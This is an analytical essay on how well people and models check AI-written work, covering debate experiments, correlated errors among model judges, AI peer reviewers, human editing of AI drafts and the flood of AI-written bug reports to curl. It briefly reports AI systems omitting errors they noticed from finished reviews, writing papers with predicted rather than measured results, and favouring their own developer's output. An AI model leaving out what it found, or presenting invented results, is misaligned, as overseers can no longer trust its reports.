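| Vote of several people, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
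| Vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate are statistically significant, but the first is weaker evidence that debate helps than it seems. People in the debate group began about nine points below the 50% that guessing would give, so their score would have risen by that much even if the debate had only confused them into answering at random. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for the single adviser. With groups this small, the debate group's final score of 57.6% isn't clearly above 50%, and the gap of nearly nine points between the two groups' final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points.

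Combining several people's verdicts helped more than having them talk. When groups discussed a debate after reading it, the share of people who were right went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confident judgements were also more likely to be correct. Among people who had read a debate and were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, although only 28% of judgements were that confident. A company could accept these verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, but a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

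These averages don't show how many people the debates misled. A net gain of 16 points could mean 16 people in 100 changed to the right answer and none to the wrong one, or 30 were corrected and 14 misled. A single adviser can do harm. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate when those advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time.

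How well debate works also depends on who can see the evidence. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier studies, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could consult a text the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate was not reliably better than having the judge answer directly, though the judges in that comparison were models. Editors who have the sources may therefore gain less from a debate than the judges who couldn't see the text.

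### Written critiques

A critic model reads a text and lists its faults. Saunders and colleagues tested this approach in 2022, and Wen and colleagues credit them with including subtle, misleading errors, which most later work on such aids has left out. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, which critiques computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. If so, having people review its critiques would add cost without improving accuracy, at least on that measure.

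A critique can miss a fault or invent one. A missed fault may leave readers more confident than they would have been without help, as the online research did in Recchia and colleagues' second study. An invented fault makes them waste time on a sound passage or spoil it. The explanations in the DeepMind experiment weren't quite critiques, since they could support either verdict, but they suggest that readers find a reasoned judgement hard to resist. Readers can check a critique for themselves if it quotes the suspect sentence beside the source that contradicts it.

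### The missing comparison

These experiments support the view that models can do most of the judging of single factual sentences. The AI fact-checker settled 85% of the sentences and was more accurate overall than a majority of lay raters. People did better on the rest, especially when they had quotations to compare, which supports the view that a well-prepared check can be quick. The experiments largely leave untested the view that expert judgement remains the standard, because nearly all the participants were lay people or students. The view that human checking becomes scarce doesn't depend on mistakes becoming harder to see, because rare mistakes already take longer to find. That view would be stronger if mistakes did become harder to see, but the main experiment with people used flawed training and old models.

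In a direct test, qualified readers would judge answers to the same questions from models of several generations, with the same time limit. The answers would contain the models' own mistakes instead of planted ones. Some readers would work alone, and others would get quotations, critiques or debates. The researchers would report how many wrong answers each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected, and compare both with the results of accepting every answer.

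Such a test takes a lot of work because good models are rarely wrong. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false acceptance rate of 40% from one of 50%, researchers need about 390 wrong answers from each model, if one person reads each answer. A model that is wrong 2% of the time has to produce about 19,500 answers to give that many wrong ones, and someone has to check whether each answer is correct. At ten minutes per answer, reading them would take 3,250 hours. Researchers could instead show readers equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which reduces the reading to 130 hours per model. But readers who find mistakes in half the answers will be more suspicious than readers who find them in one in fifty, so the shorter test would probably understate how often people accept wrong answers at work.

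## Whether model judges see what expert readers see

A model judge could read the 19,500 answers in such a test within hours, but its verdicts would be useful only if it caught mistakes that the model writing the answers had missed. Suppose one model writes product descriptions and gets 10% of them wrong, and a second model checks them and misjudges 10%. If their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of the descriptions (0.1 × 0.1), so the check catches nine errors in ten. The check catches none if both models fail on the same descriptions.

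Most real cases lie in between. If both models have an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of φ, the share of items on which both fail is

p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

If the writer and the judge each have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong in 2.8% of cases. At a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong in 4.6% of cases, so the judge misses nearly half of the writer's errors.

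### What a panel of judges is worth

Researchers have mostly measured these correlations between one judge and another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families three sets of 1,000 short reasoning items, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had answers from 100 people. On one set, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

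independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8, so people share errors too, but fewer of them. On one set of items, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On the other two sets, the best single judge beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

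Kohli counted the majority human answer as correct, and a third of the items were those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which together provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

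Better models may share more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities rise, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the strongest correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. These shared errors could cancel out the gain in accuracy. If writer and judge both cut their error rates from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the share of items on which both fail rises from 2.8% to 3.1%.

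Switching to a different type of model judge doesn't necessarily prevent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster, score texts against rubrics. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model made with high confidence. The data can't show whether the judges share a weakness or the human raters followed conventions that the rubrics left out.

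### Which sentences models and readers pick out

A judge of quality also has to value what readers value, and no answer key exists for that. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared models with people who had no instructions. They took 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own use in 120 web documents, on a site one of the researchers runs. They had 18 models from 11 companies rank each document's sentences by importance, kept the top fifth, and randomly cut each reader's highlights to the same number.

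Two lists can overlap just because both favour, say, long sentences near the start. The researchers therefore worked out how much the lists would overlap if each chosen sentence were swapped for a random one of similar length and position, and subtracted this from the real overlap:

excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences expected by chance) / sentences chosen

In a typical document, each list contains 14 of 70 sentences.

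| | Shared | Expected by chance | Excess sentences | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 0.20 |

These two models are more alike than most, but the median for all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, still 2.3 times the figure for two readers.

A model that always picked what most readers pick would agree with a typical reader more than another reader does, because individual quirks would cancel out. To estimate the highest agreement a model could reach, Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared one reader's choices with the consensus of several others. Agreement rose with the number of readers in the consensus and levelled off at about 0.056. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.047 agreement with readers, and the median model reached 0.021.

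Agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for 2024 models to 0.178 for 2026 models. Agreement between models and readers rose from 0.013 to 0.037. Both roughly tripled, so newer models choose more like readers. But the best models are already close to the ceiling for agreement with readers, and their agreement with each other is far above that ceiling.

The ceiling and the trend both rest on small samples. Only 15 documents had enough readers to trace the ceiling. The 2024 group contained no leading model and the 2026 group contained three, so the trend may reflect model size as much as age. Four models released after the analysis showed no further rise, though their releases span only a few months.

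The size of the gap also depends on the procedure. The models' lists contained their top choices, while the readers' lists were a random sample of what they had highlighted. When the researchers cut the models' lists in the same random way, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5's agreement with each other and two readers' agreement with each other fell by half. The models had also all received the same instruction, and readers given a shared instruction might agree more too. The study is therefore decent evidence that a model's choices are more likely to match another model's than a reader's, but how many times more likely is less certain.

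### One model reviewing another

A second model can also correct the first one's answer instead of only scoring it. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) tested this with 48 pairs of models on questions in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. Each model reviewed the other's answers, giving 96 combinations of writer and reviewer.

When the model Qwen3-8B reviewed mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 33.2 points. It would have risen by 39.6 points, or 6.4 more, if Qwen3-8B had answered the questions itself. The gain came from using a stronger model, but reporting only the 33.2 points would make the review look very effective.

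The reviewed answer was significantly more accurate than the stronger model's own answer in only 9 of the 96 combinations. The main reason is that reviewers tend to follow the answer they are given. Zhang and Shrestha looked at questions that the reviewer got right alone and the writer got wrong. After reading the wrong answer, a stronger reviewer answered correctly only 40% of the time, and a weaker reviewer only 17%. One question asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. There are 11, the squares of the primes up to 31. Qwen3-8B solved this alone, while Llama-3.1-8B left out 31 and answered 10. As the reviewer, Qwen3-8B wrote down the correct limit but copied Llama's list without 31 and also answered 10.

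Reviewers who saw their own earlier answers instead kept over 90% of the right ones, so a second look does little harm by itself. The remedy is to get the second answer before showing the first. Zhang and Shrestha had both models answer separately and trained a small program to choose between the answers, using signals such as the models' confidence. This was 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker one, and it cost less. But it was only 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, at nearly twice the cost, and training the program required questions with known answers.

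Asking a model judge to write its own answer first, in the same request, didn't help because it could already see the answer it was judging. Zheng and colleagues had more success in 2023 when they gave GPT-4 a solution it had written in a separate request.

The study tested only open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly without extended reasoning, so leading models may follow a wrong answer less often. Zhang and Shrestha cite one test with stronger systems, in which Claude's review raised the success rate of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, from 71.6% to 89.7%, though Claude alone reached 91.4%. The study's questions also called for short answers or programs that a computer could grade, and choosing between two essays is harder than choosing between two numbers.

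### AI peer reviewers and scientists

Scientific peer review is a better test of expert reading because the texts are long and a good reviewer has to know the field. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI systems that could search the web and read each manuscript, its supplements and its code.

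The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was and whether it had enough evidence behind it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Good in all three respects |
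|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human was statistically significant. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases. The figure for each of the other two systems was just over 30%.

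The AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, while human reviewers raised nine on average. Kim and colleagues regard this limit as a stricter bar for the AI systems, but it may also have helped them, because a reviewer limited to five points will leave out minor ones such as typos. Criticisms by the top-rated human reviewers were rated good in all three respects 544 times, compared with 259 times for GPT-5.2's. An author would therefore have learned more from the best human review.

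The advantage on significance also depends on a judgement that experts often disagree about. When two scientists assessed the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60%.

The scientists' comments help explain the AI reviewers' mistakes. The most common complaint was that a system didn't know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, but the expert pointed out that CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that an air pollution study hadn't corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the manuscript described the correction over several lines. But the AI reviewers often read the submitted code, which one expert admitted rarely doing because it takes so long.

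### Planted errors

Kim and colleagues measured how good the criticisms were, but not how many of a paper's errors the reviewers missed. Other researchers have measured this by planting errors in papers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors into 55 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The errors included reversed conclusions and numbers in the abstract that contradicted a table. Two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to check for such errors. They never found a reversed trend under the ordinary prompt. Adding the papers' figures made them find fewer errors and give higher scores.

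Those two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are now old. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers containing 357 planted errors. The table shows the share of errors these models found when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and when given detailed instructions.

| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed |
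|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Alharbi's 12.1% is therefore far too low for the best current models, though not for all of them. Misquoted sources were the hardest errors to find in astrophysics, and even GPT-5.5, given detailed instructions, found only 18% of them. A system that Zubeldia and colleagues built found 47%, because it had to download and read the cited papers. The programming assistant Claude Code could have downloaded them too, but never did.

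Most systems raised few false alarms. But when the leading systems flagged a mathematical error in an unaltered paper, they were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning, so an author would have to check each flagged error.

None of these tests included human reviewers, so they can't show whether people would have found more of the planted errors. A busy scientist who reads for the main argument might well miss a changed decimal in the abstract.

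### Why good criticisms, missed errors and poor scores can go together

Reviewers choose which flaws to mention, so they can make only accurate, important criticisms and still miss an error planted to test them. Suppose a paper has 20 flaws, including the planted error, and a reviewer accurately describes five important ones. If the planted error is equally likely to be any of the 20, the reviewer has a 25% chance of mentioning it.

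Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they tested newer models. Models replaced the scientists as assessors, after agreeing with them about as often as two scientists agree with each other. About 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms were good in all three respects, but they covered only 27% of the good criticisms that human reviewers had made. When GPT-5.4 could make fifteen criticisms instead of five, it covered 42%, with no loss of quality.

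Model reviewers may also notice an error and not report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that found 27% of the logical errors planted in 115 papers, more than the systems it was compared with. Some of the other errors appeared in its working notes but not in the finished review. Anyone who needs to know whether a paper's numbers match should therefore ask for that check separately.

Scoring is a different task again, because it requires comparing papers. A reviewer who gives every paper five good criticisms and a score of 7 helps the authors but not an editor who has to choose between papers. Alharbi's models came close to this. Without figures, their average scores were between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 for every group of papers, while human reviewers averaged 3.4 for clear rejections and 6.8 for clear acceptances. Alharbi grouped the papers by their human scores, so the human averages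 were bound to differ, but this doesn't explain why the models scored the rejected papers as highly as the accepted ones.

Other models have scored better. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an AI reviewer scored 100 ICLR papers, half of them accepted, and its scores correlated at 0.50 with those of human reviewers. But when it compared human papers with machine-written ones on the same topics, the machine-written papers won 66% of the comparisons and lost 26%. Human reviewers didn't share this preference. The model that wrote the papers had predicted the experimental results instead of running the experiments. Models from the same developer wrote and reviewed the papers, so self-preference may explain part of the difference.

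Human scores are an imperfect standard too. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, in which two committees judged the same submissions. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A model's disagreement with one human verdict is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong. But a model that gives nearly every paper the same score still fails as a judge, because its scores barely separate strong papers from weak ones.

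### How much a second AI reviewer adds

In the study by Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer made, and another human reviewer raised about 26%. No human reviewer raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points, and 82% of those points were correct. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI system would therefore only slightly reduce the variety of criticisms a journal receives.

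Replacing all three human reviewers with AI would lose more. Pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans, partly because the AI reviews were shorter. If two reviewers make the same five points, 5 of the 25 possible pairs match (20%), but if they make the same nine points, only 9 of 81 do (11%). Coverage, the share of human criticisms that the AI reviewers also raised, is easier to interpret. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. Three reviewers that each found 27% independently would have raised about 61%. Some of this shortfall would occur with any reviewers, because some flaws are harder to find than others.

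Pooling systems' findings helps more with planted errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. If the eleven systems in his ranking had missed errors independently, together they would have missed only about one error in 6,500, not seven in 100.

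All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that it was missing. A careful human reviewer might have, since its absence leaves open whether the authors reported only the results that suited them.

The eleven systems also made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many were presumably duplicates, and Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. An editor who spent one minute checking each comment would need about six hours per paper.

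## What human review adds to finished work, and what it costs

Spending six hours checking comments is worthwhile only if it improves the paper. The same is true of reviewing any AI draft before use. The reviewer's hours cost money, and the review may improve the text, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

### An experiment with thirteen models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested how much people's work improves when they get a better model. Merali recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and randomly gave each one of 13 language models or none. They did tasks from their own profession, such as choosing a steel supplier or planning a response to a scandal on social media. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. People with at least five years' experience in the field graded the results on a seven-point scale. A grade of 2 or more earned $15,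 and 5 or more earned $30.

Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 after adjustment for profession and task (3.61 to 4.17 unadjusted). The gain was 0.82 points on tasks that needed only analysis and writing. On tasks that also needed other software or long source documents, it was 0.27 points, which could be due to chance.

For the analysis and writing tasks, graders also scored answers that 11 models produced without human help. These grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Grades for answers by people who used the models didn't rise with compute.

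| Average grade | Weaker models | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5 to 6 |
| Person using the model | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |
| Person without AI | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Many readers would conclude that people improve poor drafts but spoil good ones. Merali himself writes that human intervention "appears to be destructive" with the strongest models.

People working with AI often do better than people alone, but not better than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever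 was better. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact numbers are less certain than the overall pattern.

### Why better models didn't lead to better work

Merali's participants did the tasks themselves with a chatbot at hand, and nobody gave them the answers that had scored 5 or 6 to review. His results therefore don't show that reviewers spoil good drafts. Some participants may have asked the model for a whole memo, and others only for a formula or a better phrase. One of the nine tasks did ask managers to revise a finished report, but that report was poor and had wrong figures, and the comparison with unaided models excluded this task.

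Light editing is also unlikely to have caused a drop this large. Suppose a text's grade is the average of its passages' grades, and the model's passages earn a 6 while the person's earn a 3.5. The person would have to replace about two thirds of the text to lower the grade to 4.3. Rewriting 8% would lower it only to 5.8, unless the changes introduced a serious mistake.

Merali suggests that people settle for a fixed standard instead of getting the most out of the model. The pay gave them a reason to settle, since a grade of 7 earned no more than a 5. But anyone who wanted $30 for the least effort could have pasted the task into a strong model and submitted the answer. People with the strongest models averaged about 4.3, below the grade that earned the bonus.

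People who stop once their work meets a standard should also finish sooner with a better model, but the evidence for this is weak. Among people with AI, ten times the compute was associated with 6% less time, with a margin of error from 16% less to 6% more. Merali calculates the headline figure, 8% less time for each year of model progress, as if people without AI had a model from November 2022. Part of that 8% may come from having AI at all rather than from having a better model.

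Several other explanations are possible:

- People may not have recognised that the model's answer was better than their own. Merali also considers this kind of limit, and suggests that people can improve only text that is slightly better than what they could write.
- They may have given the model only part of the task.
- They may have rewritten good text so that it wouldn't look machine-made. A grade of 0 or 1 earned nothing, and Merali says that such grades typically meant that someone had ignored the instructions or shown signs of using a bot.
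- The graders may have rewarded the models' polish and missed cases where a person's plainer version was more accurate.

Limited use of the chatbot could also hide a real effect. If a third of the participants submitted the model's answer and the rest ignored it, grades would rise by only a third of 0.51, or 0.17 points, for each tenfold increase in compute. With 167 submissions, the experiment couldn't have distinguished this from no rise, because the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.33 points to a rise of 0.27. (Limited use doesn't explain why people with weak models did better than either the models or people alone.)

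The best models' high grades are also uncertain. Graders scored 109 answers from the unaided models, about ten per model, so a model's average could easily be off by half a point.

Researchers could test this directly by giving people finished answers of known quality to edit and having graders score each answer before and after the edits. If they also varied the grade needed for a bonus, they could see whether people stop editing once an answer is good enough to earn it.

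### Where better models did help

An earlier paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), reported a different result for translation. In its experiment, 300 professional translators put short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, again with one of 13 models or none. Each tenfold increase in model compute raised their grades by 0.25 points and cut their time by 12.3%.

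Averaged over all the models, access to AI cut the time per text from ten minutes to about seven. It raised the average grade from 4.51 to 4.71, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Given the slope of 0.25, a model with a tenth of the average model's compute would have made no difference to quality, and only the stronger models would have clearly improved it.

The bonus for translators began at a grade of 6 instead of 5. This fits the idea that people work towards the grade that earns a bonus, although the average grade in both experiments was well below the threshold. Translation is also easier to check than consulting, because a translator can compare each sentence with the original, while a consultant given a plan for handling a scandal has nothing comparable to check it against. And a chatbot's translation is a complete draft from the start, so translators may have used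 more of what the model wrote.

The two experiments' results may be consistent. A rise of 0.25 points is just inside the later experiment's margin of error, and that experiment had far fewer submissions.

### People who edited finished drafts

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing review itself. In the study, 297 people with a background in computer science each edited three abstracts. Some were the published abstracts, and others were GPT-4o's summaries of the same papers. Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published one, and the editor could earn a $15 bonus if at least two accepted it.

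Editors who didn't know the source changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones, often because they found the AI abstracts more readable. The source made no difference to the reviewers' decisions. Acceptance correlated with the number of edits, and careful style edits seemed to help, especially when editors knew that a model had written the abstract. This is some evidence that editing doesn't spoil good drafts. But Hazra and colleagues randomly assigned the abstracts, not the amount of editing, so the editors who made more changes may also have been better editors.

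*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used the keystroke records from that trial to study how people revise. Language models consistently improved measures of sentence quality, but making them follow human revision patterns lowered the quality. By those measures, people's way of revising was not the best available.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that when people revised AI-written stories, the stories differed more from each other but were rated less creative than stories written entirely by AI. The experiment split story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and a person did one of these jobs while AI did the rest. When people did the planning, the stories were also more varied, and they were as creative as those written entirely by AI.

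The raters weren't experts, and lay readers often prefer the smoothness of machine prose. Each version of the experiment also produced fewer than 30 chains of drafts. Still, the result shows that editing can lower one kind of quality while raising another. A magazine might prefer the AI's version of any one story and still have reason to want the twenty stories it publishes to differ.

An editor can also change too little. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people who write audio descriptions of videos, cites earlier work on editors who accept flawed machine text or make small changes when they should rewrite it. Counting edits is therefore not a reliable way to judge whether a draft was good.

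### How long review takes

Reviewing a good draft can take as long as reviewing a poor one. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts of 24 patient reports. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed about 8% of the content. But they reported saving no significant time, because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. The study calls this an "accountability paradox".

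The physicians found one minor problem and nothing dangerous in the 24 reports, but that sample is too small to justify reading less. By the 3/q rule of thumb, it shows only that dangerous errors affect fewer than about one report in eight.

A draft that needs more work takes much longer. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 scientists wrote a climate report with an AI assistant and went through 104 versions. They logged about 46.5 hours, roughly 3.5 hours each. Nearly three quarters of that time went into the stage in which the sections doubled in length and the number of references grew from 26 in the AI draft to 79. The total therefore includes time spent adding material as well as checking it. The log is approximate, since it may include idle time and leaves out any proofreading done elsewhere.

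The nearest measured case for a whole organisation is in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they take effect. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes only part of this increase to AI, with a main estimate of 1.46 times the earlier output for the same developer.

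The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The table applies these shares to every 100 pull requests the company had produced in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with written comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
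| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Automated review covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. Requiring a full human review of every change would have limited the company's gain, but the company let many changes skip that review.

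Pull requests that one company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval or rejection than others by the same developer, after adjustment for month and size. They also received about 9% more comments from people. That time includes waiting, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20% longer reading. AI also wasn't assigned to changes at random, and it may have written the more complicated ones.

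The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. After an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than the general increase in activity would predict. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that the lost review was unnecessary. A security hole or code that is hard to maintain may not lead to a reversal for years. Programs also have automatic tests, which reports lack, so an office that cut its reading of reports in the same way would have less protection.

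Automated review takes up some human time too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. The results didn't support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume.

### Which of a reviewer's jobs a better model replaces

A reviewer may check a text for errors, fit it to its use, or take responsibility for it. Better models mainly reduce the need to check for errors, because they make fewer, unless a single mistake could do great harm. Reviewers may also be unable to improve a better model's text. In Merali's later experiment, people improved the output of models that wrote about as well as they did, but not that of the strongest models. A firm that upgrades its model may therefore need fewer people to check for errors, though they may need to be more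 skilled.

Fitting a text to its use depends on facts the model hasn't been given. A consultant may know that a client has just lost its largest customer, or that its director never reads past the first page. Even a better model can't use such facts unless someone supplies them. Merali's analysis and writing tasks gave participants no such advantage, because the instructions contained the facts about the invented company. His experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a reviewer who knows the client can add.

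People can do some of this fitting before the model writes anything. Li and colleagues found that human planning made stories more varied without making them less creative, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. These findings don't prove that a good brief can replace editing, because the stories had no client to satisfy and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish cause. People also notice some requirements only when they see the draft, for example when a correct sentence would offend its recipient.

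Of the reviewer's jobs, taking responsibility is the least affected by a better model. However rarely it happens, a patient who receives the wrong treatment needs someone to explain the decision and answer for it. The rules determine how much a reviewer has to read before taking that responsibility. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes looking for errors in a report and 10 minutes adapting it to its reader. If a better model makes a 5-minute search sufficient, the review takes 15 minutes instead of 30. But if the reviewer has to verify every line before signing, as the physicians did, the review still takes 30 minutes.

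An organisation can instead let people sign for work they haven't fully read. It might check one report in ten and accept that there will be mistakes in the others, which is reasonable if it can compensate anyone harmed by them. But the recipient can then no longer take a signature as evidence that someone has checked the text. The same is true of the software company's approvals without comment, which may have followed a careful reading or none at all.

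## How journals, software projects and other recipients have changed their checking

A company can decide how much of its own output to read before using it. A journal editor or the maintainer of a free program has less control, because the texts come from strangers, who don't bear the burden of reading them. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan, lists 50 kinds of text whose numbers were once limited by the effort they took, including grant proposals, insurance claims, requests for government records and tips to journalists. It ranks the evidence for each kind and marks claims that are unverified or come from companies with a stake in them.

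When recipients have too much to read, a quick way to reject worthless texts solves the problem if most of the texts are worthless. It saves little if most are sound, because each sound text still needs a response. Duplicates may be sound too, but only the first copy is useful.

### Bad reports, then too many good ones

Curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. A security hole in it could therefore affect nearly everyone. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, paying people who reported such holes. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that it would stop on 31 January 2026. By then it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes that more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability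 in earlier years, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours and none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. The worst reports of that period named functions that didn't exist and described crashes that had never happened.

By April the invented reports had almost disappeared. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities back at 15% to 16%. But reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. In *The pressure* (2026), written in May, Stenberg counts more than one report a day and says he spends nearly all his time on them.

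The next table combines these rates with invented times of three hours to assess a report and eight hours to fix and document a confirmed vulnerability.

| Over 100 days | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 50 | 100 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 2.5 | 15 |
| Hours assessing reports | 150 | 300 |
| Hours fixing and documenting | 20 | 120 |
| Total hours | 170 | 420 |
| Hours per confirmed vulnerability | 68 | 28 |

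Each vulnerability takes less than half as much work as before, but the team has about two and a half times as much work in total. Three hours per report may also be too low for the newer reports. In October slides titled *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that a report takes hours to days and that better reports take longer.

A filter would have solved most of the problem in 2025, but not in 2026. About 15% of the 2026 reports described vulnerabilities, and about 43% described ordinary bugs. A perfect filter that removed the rest would still leave roughly 58 reports per 100 days, more than the project received in total at the 2025 rate.

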